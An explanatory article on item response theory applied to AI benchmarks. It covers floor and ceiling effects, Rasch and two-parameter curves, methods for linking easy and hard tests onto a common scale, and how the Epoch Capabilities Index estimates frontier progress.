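# Item response theory for weak and strong AI models: difficulty calibration, floor and ceiling effects, and the common scale

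## Floor effects, ceiling effects and the idea of a common scale

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for test results. Researchers use a record of who answered which question correctly to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on the same numerical scale. Psychologists and educational researchers developed the method for aptitude and school tests, and admissions tests such as the GRE use it. Over the past decade, AI researchers have adopted it to deal with the problem that a test too hard for one generation of AI models soon becomes too easy for a later one.

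*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a floor effect and one of a ceiling effect. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor, GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, many at research level, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. WinoGrande is a commonsense test of about 1,000 questions. In each, the test-taker must choose which of two options an ambiguous word refers to (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*). Two much later OpenAI models, o1 and o3 at their high reasoning settings, would both score near the top of this test, so their scores would not show the difference between them.

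Those are expected scores, but measured scores behave in much the same way. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and Gemini score below 2% on FrontierMath. The hardest part of that collection, Tier 4, currently has 43 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. By the autumn of 2026, LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which aggregates results, listed 26 models with scores from 0% to 100%, so the same small set of problems now shows both floor and ceiling effects.

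### Items, benchmarks and the two effects

An item is one question or task in an evaluation, and unless stated otherwise a grader marks each answer right or wrong. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with one reported score, usually the percentage right. A floor effect occurs when models of different ability get nearly the same score because the items are too hard for all of them. A ceiling effect occurs when they get nearly the same score because the items are too easy for all of them. The floor can be above 0%. For example, a model that picks at random between the two answers to each WinoGrande item scores about 50%.

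Both effects depend on which models one wants to tell apart. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) distinguish two conditions that are often both called saturation. In the first, the best two or three models reach about 95%, and in the second, most models pass 90%. They argue that a benchmark is obsolete only in the second condition. That seems right for a benchmark meant to cover the whole field, but a benchmark in the first condition is still of little use for comparing the best three models.

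*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the spread of the top five scores on each of 60 language-model benchmarks with its sampling error, and rated 29 of the benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. That count depends on a judgment call about the sampling error. To keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, the paper calculated the error as if a benchmark of 10,000 items had only 100. When it used the full number, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of its five saturation classes, though their order from most to least saturated changed much less (rank correlation 0.92). The measure also picks up bunching among the leading models at any score level, so some of the 29 may be stuck well below the maximum. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, but the data give little reason to think that ceilings are rare.

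### The response curve

Item response theory gives each model a number for its ability, written θ, and each item a number for its difficulty, written b. A response curve then states the chance that a model of a given ability gets the item right. The simplest one is the one-parameter or Rasch curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The chance of a correct answer depends on ability θ and difficulty b only through their difference, θ − b. For an item that can't be answered correctly by guessing, difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

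The Rasch curve is easiest to work with through odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are exp(θ − b), so their natural logarithm, called the logit, is θ − b. Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. If a model's ability is 2 logits above an item's difficulty, its odds of success are e², or about 7.4 to 1, and its chance of success is 7.4 / 8.4, or 88%.

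| θ − b (logits) | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 to 55 | 2% |
| −2 | 1 to 7.4 | 12% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 6 | 403 to 1 | 99.8% |

Each row of the table is 2 logits above the previous one. That step raises the score by 38 percentage points in the middle of the table but by less than 2 at the bottom. Two strong models can therefore score 98% and nearly 100% while their odds of success differ sevenfold.

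The same thing happens at the floor, and small benchmarks make it worse. If a benchmark has 43 equally hard items, and one model's ability is 4 logits below their difficulty and another's is 6 logits below, the stronger model's odds of answering each item correctly are more than seven times the weaker model's. But the stronger model still gets all 43 wrong 46% of the time, and the weaker model does so 90% of the time, so both score 0% about four times in ten.

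Items differ in more than difficulty. Some separate models sharply, so that everything below a certain ability fails and everything above it succeeds, while on others the chance of success creeps up slowly. The two-parameter curve adds a discrimination a for each item, which sets how steeply the chance rises near the item's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When a = 1, this is the Rasch curve, and a model 2 logits above an item has an 88% chance of answering it correctly. That chance is 98% if a = 2 and 73% if a = 0.5. Where ability equals difficulty, the curve rises at a rate of 25a percentage points per logit.

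Ho and colleagues apply this curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Their scale, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, sets its zero and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the opening example is easy to check. Their fit puts o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51, both at the high setting, and the curve turns those abilities into WinoGrande scores of 90.7% and 92.5%. Sampling error alone would give this 1.8-point difference a standard error of about 1.2 points if the two models' mistakes are independent. Yet the 0.23-unit gap in ability is about five months of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues estimate for the best models, 0.55 units a year.

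A common scale is possible because item difficulty cancels out when two models are compared on the same item. If models with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ attempt an item of difficulty b, their odds of answering correctly are exp(θ₁ − b) and exp(θ₂ − b). The ratio of these odds is exp(θ₁ − θ₂), which does not depend on the item. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses Georg Rasch's term for this property, specific objectivity. If it holds, the models' abilities can be compared even when one takes easy items and the other takes hard ones.

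Even after conversion to logits, the gap between two models can differ widely from one test to another. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite scores of 87.6% for GPT-4.1 and 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH 500, a mathematics benchmark. On one of their own tasks, which requires a written proof that a computer can check, the same models scored 35% and 94%. A ceiling on MATH 500 explains part of the difference, but converting to logits should correct for a simple ceiling, and the gap is still only 0.36 logits on MATH 500 compared with 3.4 on the proof task. Steeper items in the proof task might account for some of that, as might faulty items that hold down the top scores on MATH 500. The two tests may also draw on different abilities. DeepSeek 3.1's results suggest this, since it scored 91.5% on MATH 500, slightly above Gemini, but 49% on the proofs.

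### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Researchers infer θ and b from a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) in each cell. For example, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) filled such a table with the answers of 192 language models to more than 5,000 questions from safety benchmarks.

The usual procedure starts from provisional values for every ability and every difficulty. The response curve then gives the probability of the result in each cell, which is P where the model was right and 1 − P where it was wrong. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, the probability of the whole table if the provisional values were true. A computer adjusts the values until the likelihood is as large as it can get. Abilities and difficulties have to be estimated together, like two unknowns in two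 equations, because an item is hard if it is solved mostly by able models, and a model is able if it solves hard items. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the analyst has to choose where zero lies.

A toy case shows what comes out. Suppose earlier work has already settled the difficulties. One model takes three items at −2, 0 and 2 and gets two right. On the Rasch curve its estimated ability is the θ at which its three chances add up to 2, which is 1.11. Another model takes three harder items, at 0, 2 and 4, and gets one right, and its θ comes out at 0.89. The raw scores are 67% and 33%, and the two models are about equally able. (Three answers settle very little, of course. Each estimate has a standard error of roughly 1.5 logits.)

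The toy case also shows that with the Rasch curve, the ability estimate for a given set of items depends only on how many answers were right, not on which ones. With the two-parameter curve, a right answer on a highly discriminating item counts for more. With either curve, the ranking seldom differs much from a ranking by average score when all the models took the same items. *GIM* (2026), which fits abilities to 47 model configurations on a largely shared set of tasks, reports a high rank correlation between ability and average score. The case for using item response theory instead of average scores is strongest when the models took different items.

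AI models differ in two ways from the people for whom psychologists designed item response theory. First, a person may answer the same question differently on another day, but a model run with its randomness switched off often repeats itself exactly, as Truong and Koyejo note. An "88% chance" is then best read as the share of items of that difficulty that the model gets right. Second, there is no natural population of models, so the rows of the table are whichever models the researchers chose to run. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) added four weak models to eight strong ones because the strong ones alone would have solved most items, leaving little sign of how the items differ.

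### Where the method came from

Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published his curve in a 1960 book on intelligence and attainment tests. In the United States, the psychometrician Frederic Lord had been studying the relation between ability and test scores since the early 1950s. The statistician Allan Birnbaum contributed the logistic curve with a discrimination parameter to the textbook that Lord and Melvin Novick published in 1968. In 2016, John Lalor, Hao Wu and Hong Yu used crowd workers' answers to build a scale for a language-understanding task, then placed a neural network on it. Starting the same year, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, José Hernández-Orallo and their colleagues treated machine-learning systems themselves as the test-takers. This early work concerned systems far weaker than today's. The method is now common enough that *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*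 (2026) uses abilities from item response theory as the true values against which it judges other ways of measuring a model.

### The argument for a common scale

Suppose one model has taken only an easy benchmark and another only a hard one, and someone concludes from their θ values that the second is more able. That conclusion requires the first four of these premises, and a claim about the size of the difference also requires the fifth.

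1. There are enough informative answers to tie the tests together. An answer says little about ability when its outcome was never in doubt. In a simulation in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026), the test-takers improve until a quarter of them answer everything correctly. Those perfect records are identical, so no statistical model can separate the people behind them.

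2. The response curves have the right shape at their ends. Both formulas run from 0 to 1, but guessing can keep a very weak model above 0 and a faulty item can keep a very strong one below 1. Faults are no rarity: in June 2026 Epoch AI released a version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

3. Items keep their difficulty from weak models to strong ones. The algebra that removed b assumed that b was the same number for both models. Rivera and colleagues caution that their own item values come from one particular set of models, and that future models will need a fresh calibration, meaning a new estimate of the items' difficulty and discrimination.

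4. One ability accounts for the answers. Under either curve, as *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out, a model with a higher θ has the better predicted chance on every item without exception. A model that is ahead on code and behind on images does not fit that picture.

5. For claims about how much or how fast, distances on the scale mean something. "0.55 units a year" describes a steady pace only if a unit among weak models stands for as much as a unit among strong ones. One could stretch the top half of the scale to twice its length, redraw the response curves to match, and predict exactly the same answers with every model still in the same order.

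Comparing models requires only the first four premises, but measuring the gap between two models, or how fast the best models improve, also requires the fifth.

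## Linking: how an easy test and a hard test come to share a scale

Two θ values are comparable only if they have the same zero and the same unit. Linking puts the results of different tests on one such scale, using items or models that the tests share. This step is necessary because fitting response curves to each test separately does not give the tests a common zero and unit.

### A scale with no zero or unit of its own

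The zero of a Rasch scale is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction. With the two-parameter curve, the unit is arbitrary too. An ability of 2, a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1 give a 73% chance of success, and so do an ability of 4, a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 0.5. Statisticians say that such a scale is not identified, because different sets of values predict exactly the same answers, and collecting more answers can't show which set is right. The Rasch curve fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to 1.

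Ho and colleagues tied their scale to the WinoGrande benchmark. Choosing a different benchmark would have changed every number on the scale but none of the predicted scores. Educational testing usually sets the scale by giving the test-takers in the calibration sample an average ability (θ) of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* objects that a θ of 0 then shows only how a person compares with that sample, not what someone at that level can do.

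This convention is harmless within one calibration and misleading across two. Suppose one team calibrates an easy benchmark on ten small models, another team calibrates a hard benchmark on ten leading models, and each sets its own average to 0. A small model may come out at 0.5 and a leading model at −0.5, though the leading model is far more able. If the response curves hold, the two scales differ only by a stretch and a shift:

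θ(easy scale) = u × θ(hard scale) + v

Difficulties convert in the same way, and discriminations are divided by u. Linking means estimating u and v, or only v with the Rasch curve.

### How schools join one grade to the next

School testing programs faced this problem long before AI researchers did. A single test can't track children's growth over many years, because it would be too hard for the youngest and too easy for the oldest. Instead, programs give each grade its own test and link the tests, which is called vertical scaling. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) also calls this vertical equating. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, reserves "equating" for alternate forms of one test with interchangeable scores. Scores from a third-grade test and a sixth-grade test are not interchangeable, even after linking.

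If third-graders and fourth-graders each average 60% on their own grade's test, the fourth-graders may be more able and their test harder, or the two groups and the two tests may be similar. Kolen and Brennan (2014), in the standard textbook *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking*, stress the need to separate differences between groups from differences between tests. To do that, the groups or the tests must have something in common. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone described one method in 1925. *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* explains that if students in two grades answer the same item, the share who get it right in each grade can be used to estimate how far apart the grades are.

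Testing programs use a block of shared items. Students in neighboring grades take the same block along with their own tests, and a series of these blocks links all the grades. Moses gives the long-standing recommendation of at least 20 shared items or 20% of the test, and adds that they should be representative of the test and similar to it in average difficulty. Another option is to randomly assign students the test for their own grade or for an adjacent grade. The Iowa Test of Basic Skills has used a separate "scaling test" with content from every grade, which students in all grades take in addition to their own test. The simplest design has the same students take both tests, but tiredness, practice and test order can then affect the scores.

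The most direct linking method is concurrent calibration. The analyst puts the answers from all grades into one table, leaves a cell blank where a student never saw an item, and fits all the abilities and difficulties at once. A common item has the same difficulty for every grade that took it, which puts the grades on one scale. Winsteps' *Equating and linking tests*, a guide for users of a Rasch-fitting program, describes the method as convenient but hazardous, because items that are much too easy or too hard for the students who took them can skew the result. It recommends analyzing each test separately first, then plotting the common items' difficulties from one analysis against those from the other.

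With separate calibrations, the analyst uses those same common items to find u and v. Suppose three of them have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3 on the easy test's scale, and −1.5, −1 and −0.5 on the hard test's scale. They are spread twice as widely on the easy test's scale, so u = 2. Their averages are 2 and −1, so v = 2 − 2 × (−1) = 4. A model with an ability of 0 on the hard test's scale has an ability of 4 on the easy test's scale, and a model with an ability of 1 has an ability of 6. Gary Marco published this mean/sigma method in 1977. The mean/mean method (Loyd and Hoover, 1980) calculates u from the average discriminations instead.

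Both methods rely on separate estimates of a and b, which can't be trusted individually for items far from the test-takers' level. For example, an item with a = 1 and b = −4 and an item with a = 0.8 and b = −4.9 have response curves that differ by at most about half a percentage point for abilities between −1 and 1. Test-takers in that range would answer the two items almost identically, yet the mean/sigma method would treat the 0.9 difference in difficulty as real. Kolen and Brennan's chapter *Item Response Theory Methods* (2014) cites two methods that avoid this by matching whole curves. Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord (1983) add up the response curves of the common items to get the expected number of right answers at each ability. They then choose u and v to minimize the sum of squared differences between the two calibrations' totals over a range of abilities. Tomokazu Haebara (1980)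 compares the curves item by item.

Moses notes that concurrent calibration tends to produce a narrower spread of scores than separate calibration. He adds that every method assumes, among other things, that an item is equally difficult in each grade and that the tests all measure one ability.

### Three tests and two models

A small example with two AI models shows the whole calculation. It uses three tests of 100 items each. All the items in a test are equally hard, which keeps the arithmetic simple. A weak model scores 50% on the easy test and 12% on the middle one. A strong model scores 88% on the middle test and 50% on the hard one. The two models have only the middle test in common.

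1. Set the zero by giving the easy test a difficulty of 0. The weak model scores 50% on it, so the weak model's ability is also 0.
2. The weak model's odds on the middle test are 12 to 88, and the natural logarithm of 12/88 is −1.99. The middle test is therefore 2 logits harder than the weak model is able, so its difficulty is 2.
3. The strong model's odds on the middle test are 88 to 12, which puts it 2 logits above that test, at an ability of 4.
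4. The strong model scores 50% on the hard test, so the hard test's difficulty is also 4.

The strong model is 4 logits above the weak one. The Rasch curve now also predicts the two scores that nobody measured:

| | Easy test (b = 0) | Middle test (b = 2) | Hard test (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (θ = 0) | 50% | 12% | 2% (predicted) |
| Strong model (θ = 4) | 98% (predicted) | 88% | 50% |

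The predicted scores are at the ceiling of the easy test and the floor of the hard one, where a direct comparison would have been least useful. The 4-logit gap between the models comes entirely from the middle test. The two scores of 50% only place the easy and hard tests on the scale.

If a model scores a proportion p on n equally hard items, the logit of its score has a standard error of about 1/√(np(1 − p)), which is 0.31 logits for a score of 12% or 88% on 100 items. The gap combines two such errors, so its standard error is √(0.31² + 0.31²), or 0.44 logits, and its 95% interval runs from about 3.1 to 4.9 logits. The prediction for the strong model on the easy test also includes the error in that test's difficulty, and its interval runs from about 95.5% to 99.3%.

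Running the strong model on the easy test would allow a comparison of the two models on that test alone. The standard error of the gap would be about 0.78 logits, because a score of 98% gives little information about ability. The strong model would also have a 16% chance of getting all 100 items right, which would leave the gap with no finite estimate.

Running both missing combinations and fitting everything together would take 200 more answers and reduce the standard error from 0.44 to 0.34. Giving both models 100 extra middle items would take the same number of answers and reduce the standard error to 0.31, so adding items at the right difficulty is more efficient than filling in the whole table.

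### How error adds up along a chain

To compare models that are further apart, one can add more tests and models. The strong model takes a new test on which it scores 12%, a still stronger model scores 88% on that test, and so on. Each middle test covers another 4 logits and adds its own random error. The variances of independent errors add, so the standard error grows with the square root of the number of middle tests. Errors in the same direction add directly. For instance, if the stronger model has seen some of the items in training, its score is too high and the estimated gap is too wide. The last column below assumes that this happens at every middle test and adds 0.2 logits each time.

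| Middle tests in the chain | Gap between first and last model (logits) | Standard error from random error | Accumulated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.62 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 32 | 1.23 | 1.6 |

Random error is a smaller concern than bias. It grows more slowly than the gap, so it falls from 11% of the gap with one middle test to 4% with eight. Longer tests reduce random error but not the bias, which stays at 5% of the gap and does not show up in the standard error.

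Long-running school and admissions tests have this problem because each new form inherits the errors of the forms before it. Moses cites a study that found evidence of drift in the SAT's verbal and mathematics scales between 1963 and 1973. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT's makers linked each new form to four old ones instead of one. With several links, a bad one is easier to spot because its results differ from the others'.

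Shortening a chain by stretching its links too far makes it less precise. If two models stand 4 logits below and 4 logits above a single test of 100 items, they score 2% and 98%, and their 8-logit gap has a standard error of 1.06, compared with 0.62 when two middle tests are used. Doubling the single test to 200 items makes the total number of answers equal, but the standard error is still 0.75. For a fixed number of answers, the most efficient spacing puts the models about 2.4 logits on either side of each test, where they score about 8% and 92%. In practice, somewhat closer spacing is safer because guessing and faulty items cause the most error near the ends of the curve.

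### Bridging models

Much of the work in linking school tests is needed because a child can't take every test. AI models don't get tired, and a model that starts each item afresh learns nothing from the previous one, so researchers can usually give the same models both tests. In one of the data sets that Truong and Koyejo use, from the Open LLM Leaderboard, 4,416 models all answered the same 21,176 questions, giving a complete table of more than 93 million answers.

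Tables that researchers assemble from published results are much emptier. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks to increase the overlap, but their 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks still filled only about a fifth of the cells. Some gaps are hard to fill because a developer has withdrawn the model, the items are private or the runs cost too much, but most exist because nobody chose to run those models on those benchmarks.

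A table with no missing responses can still link two tests poorly. Suppose the weak model from the example takes a very hard test and gets all 100 items wrong. This result is likely (78%) if the test is 6 logits above the model, and nearly certain if it is 10 or 20 logits above. The zeros therefore set a minimum distance between model and test but no maximum, and adding a hundred more weak models that also score zero would not set one.

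A bridging model links two tests by scoring away from the floor and the ceiling on both. In the example, the weak model bridges the easy and middle tests, and the strong model bridges the middle and hard ones. With scores of 50% and 12% on 100 items each, a single bridging model estimates the difference in difficulty between two tests with a standard error of 0.37 logits. Averaging the estimates from four such models would halve the standard error if their errors were independent. Using four models would also provide a check, because if one is unusually good at the subject of one test, its estimate will differ from the other three.

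With the two-parameter curve, joining two separate calibrations through bridging models takes at least two models of clearly different ability. Each model has one ability on each scale, which gives one equation, and there are two unknowns, u and v. If two bridging models are 1 unit apart on the first scale and 1.5 units apart on the second, one unit of the first scale equals 1.5 units of the second. If the two models are close together in ability, small errors in their scores cause a large error in this ratio, and the resulting error in converted values grows with distance from the bridging models. A single shared item gives both equations, because it has a difficulty and a discrimination on each scale.

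A bridging model must also be set up the same way on both tests. A model that works with tools and a large reasoning budget on one test and answers directly on the other is in effect two models, and the difference in set-up affects the estimated distance between the tests. This is a concern with published scores. Ho and colleagues note that the results they collected from outside sources were generally not produced with the same scaffold (the software that surrounds a model during a test) for every model on a benchmark.

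The newest and hardest benchmarks usually have the fewest bridging models. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Their difficulty estimates are also much more uncertain than those of other benchmarks.

### When nothing bridges the gap

Suppose a group of weak models and a group of strong models all take the same easy and hard tests. The weak models score between 20% and 80% on the easy tests and 0% on the hard ones. The strong models score 100% on the easy tests and between 20% and 80% on the hard ones. Although every model has a score on every test, no model links the easy tests to the hard ones, because none scores above 0% and below 100% on both.

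Now add the same constant to the abilities of all the strong models and the difficulties of all the hard tests. The predictions for strong models on hard tests do not change, because both sides of θ − b move together. Nor do the predictions for weak models on easy tests, because neither side moves. The only cells that could limit the constant are the 0% and 100% scores. Take one weak model at the level of an easy test and one strong model at the level of a hard test, with 100 items in each test, and let G be the gap between the two levels. The chance that the weak model fails every hard item and the strong model passes every easy one is:

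| Gap G (logits) | Chance of these perfect and zero scores |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 8 | 94% |
| 12 | 99.9% |
| 20 | almost 100% |

A gap of 4 logits fits the scores badly, but anything above about 6 fits well, and the fit keeps improving as the gap grows. The scores therefore set a minimum for the gap between the two groups but no maximum. The strong models are certainly more able, and comparisons within each group are unaffected. If the 0% and 100% cells were instead blank because nobody had run those combinations, even the order of the two groups would be unknown.

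Software may still produce an estimate, because many fitting procedures penalize extreme values, partly to keep estimates from becoming infinite. Ho and colleagues, for example, start every ability and difficulty at 0 and apply a mild penalty of this kind. Their benchmarks overlap, but the same procedure applied to two floating groups would return a finite gap whose size depended largely on the strength of the penalty. One way to check for this is to refit with a weaker penalty and see whether the gap widens. The remedy is to run models of intermediate ability, often available as older or smaller versions of current ones, and to write a test of intermediate difficulty if those models still score near 0% or 100% on everything.

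## The Epoch Capabilities Index: joining benchmarks into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the largest attempt so far to put weak and strong models on one scale. Epoch AI maintains it, using the approach that Ho and colleagues set out in December 2025. The index links benchmarks through the models tested on them, as in the example with three tests and two models, but fits dozens of benchmarks and far more models together.

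### The data and the fit

The index applies the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability (θ), D the benchmark's difficulty (b) and α its slope (a).

Ho and colleagues took their scores from Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up, including FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. The other scores came from outside sources. When a model had several scores on one benchmark from different settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest. The main analysis covers models from 2023 onward.

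They estimated 253 values from 1,324 scores, about seven per model. These values were 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus the two they fixed for WinoGrande. They used least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Their mild penalty on extreme values is an L2 penalty with a strength of 0.1, which grows with the square of each value.

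Under least squares, a score at the floor or ceiling has little influence. If a model scores 0%, predictions of 1% and 0.01% are both off by at most one percentage point, even though they are 4.6 logits apart. The positions of models and benchmarks on the scale therefore depend mostly on the scores in between.

Ho and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to test how well the curve predicts scores. They fitted it to nine tenths of the scores, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this for each tenth. The mean squared error was 0.0098, so predictions typically missed by about 10 percentage points. A single score therefore gives only a rough estimate of a model's position on the scale, and the index depends on combining several.

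### What benchmark averages leave out

Ho and colleagues used benchmark averages because they wanted a wide range of tasks and difficulties, and item-level results are not available for many benchmarks.

One drawback is that the weight given to a set of answers depends on how the questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although the underlying answers would be the same. Least squares also treats all scores as equally reliable, regardless of how many questions each benchmark has. A score of 50% has a standard error from sampling of 7.6 percentage points on the 43 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, but only 0.4 points on the roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

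Averaging also changes the shape of the curve. Suppose half of a benchmark's items have difficulty −2, the other half have difficulty 2, and every item follows the Rasch curve exactly. Models with abilities of −2, 0 and 2 would score 26%, 50% and 74%, and a benchmark curve with a slope of 0.53 fits those three scores perfectly. A model with an ability of 6 would score 99.1%, but the fitted curve reaches 99.1% only at an ability of 8.9. Calibrating the benchmark on the three middle models would therefore overestimate the strong model's ability by almost 3 logits. Including strong models with known abilities in the fit would give a steeper slope, which would reduce the error at the top but introduce errors in the middle.

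An average score doesn't show which items a model got wrong. A few faulty items, or items that are unexpectedly hard for strong models, can lower the score, and the lower score is the only sign of them in the data.

### How fast the frontier rises

Ho and colleagues estimated growth from frontier models, meaning those that set a new record on the scale when they came out. The ability of these models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting (2.65). The ability estimates don't use release dates or data on computing power, so the fairly straight line over time comes from the benchmark scores.

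To check whether a few benchmarks were responsible for the result, Ho and colleagues dropped a random share of the benchmarks, refitted everything and repeated this 100 times. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on any one benchmark. The check can't detect a bias that most of the benchmarks share, and Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

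Changing the anchor made very little difference. The small changes probably came from the penalty, which pulls values toward zero on a scale that the anchor defines.

The starting date mattered more. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 scores from before 2023, the estimated growth rate fell to 0.42 units a year (0.37 to 0.46), an interval that barely overlaps the original one. Progress may have been slower in those years, but the early data are also sparse, so the links between old and new models are weak.

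Ho and colleagues also checked for gaming, in which developers tune their models to particular benchmarks or publish only flattering scores. They counted a benchmark as "optimized for" if a leading developer had ever reported a score on it. They compared nine such benchmarks with ten others, all from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly hard. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the "optimized for" group, equivalent to about two and a half months of frontier progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large (average p-value 0.22), so the difference was not statistically significant.

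With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. It also cannot detect tuning that raises every model by the same number of units on a benchmark, because the fit would give that benchmark a lower difficulty and leave the abilities unchanged. It can detect only tuning that helps some models more than others, which would affect the growth rate if newer models benefited more than older ones.

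### Looking for accelerations

A long series of ability estimates might show that progress has sped up, which is hard to see on a single benchmark because models go from very low to very high scores so quickly. Ho and colleagues tested how reliably this works on simulated data, where they knew the true abilities. In a typical simulation, 600 models appeared over ten years, and each took a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks. Ability rose steadily until a set date and then two, four or eight times as fast, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old rate. Their detector fitted two joined straight lines to the estimated abilities of frontier models and reported an acceleration if the second line was steeper by at least a set ratio.

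With moderate noise, the detector found a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. In simulations with no acceleration, the false positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the detector for flagging possible accelerations for further study.

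The simulation also left out floor and ceiling effects, the problem that the scale is supposed to solve. It kept only scores within bounds such as 5% to 95%, and it generated them from the same curve that the fit assumes. In the real data, most scores on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench are near the bottom. After a real acceleration, many scores on the available benchmarks would be near 100%, so there would be fewer informative scores when they would be most useful for detecting it.

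On the real scores, the detector put a breakpoint in spring 2024. Growth was 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, a 1.95-fold acceleration, just under the threshold of 2. Adding the scores from before 2023 reduced the ratio to about 1.7. Because false alarms are so frequent, this would be weak evidence on its own. Ho and colleagues note that another measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, may also have begun to grow faster in 2024. Epoch AI adds that a real acceleration might be gradual, which a method that looks for a single breakpoint is poorly suited to detect.

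### The published index

Epoch AI publishes the scale in different units, called ECI points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are 0.84 units apart in Ho and colleagues' table, so one of the paper's units is about 24 ECI points, and the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. At that pace, the frontier would have risen from 150 at GPT-5's release in August 2025 to 161 in early June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, scored 162.5, which is close to the forecast, even though most of the forecast period came after the paper's data.

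Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* puts the number of benchmarks at nearly 40 at launch, and a later outside summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index*, puts it at more than 50. Epoch AI also added older benchmarks, with scores from developers' own reports, because a wider range of difficulties makes the estimates more precise. Developers may choose which results to report, so Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards. Epoch AI refits the whole table with every update, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody has tested it again.

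Benchmarks differ greatly in the range of ability they cover. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. At 13 points a year, the frontier makes that gain in one year on ARC-AGI and in almost three years on WeirdML.

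The data Epoch AI used for a September 2026 analysis show how precision varies along the scale. Epoch AI calculated the intervals by repeating the fit on 500 bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the data.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B (April 2023) | 54.3 | 32.6 to 71.8 | 39.2 |
| LLaMA-7B (February 2023) | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 | 17.8 |
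| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 9.3 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |

The weakest model in the table has an interval twelve times as wide as o3's. Part of the difference comes from the choice of anchors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty by definition, and an error in the measured distance between them has a larger effect on the scores of models further away. A 10% error in that distance would move a model at 54 by 7 to 11 points and a model at 162 by 1 to 4. The rest probably reflects a shortage of benchmarks at the right level for such weak models.

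ECI also becomes less precise as a model approaches the ceiling of the hardest benchmarks. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simple curve for each benchmark to convert scores into ECI. On the private part of FrontierMath Tier 4, a score of 50% corresponds to an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% to 176 ± 4.

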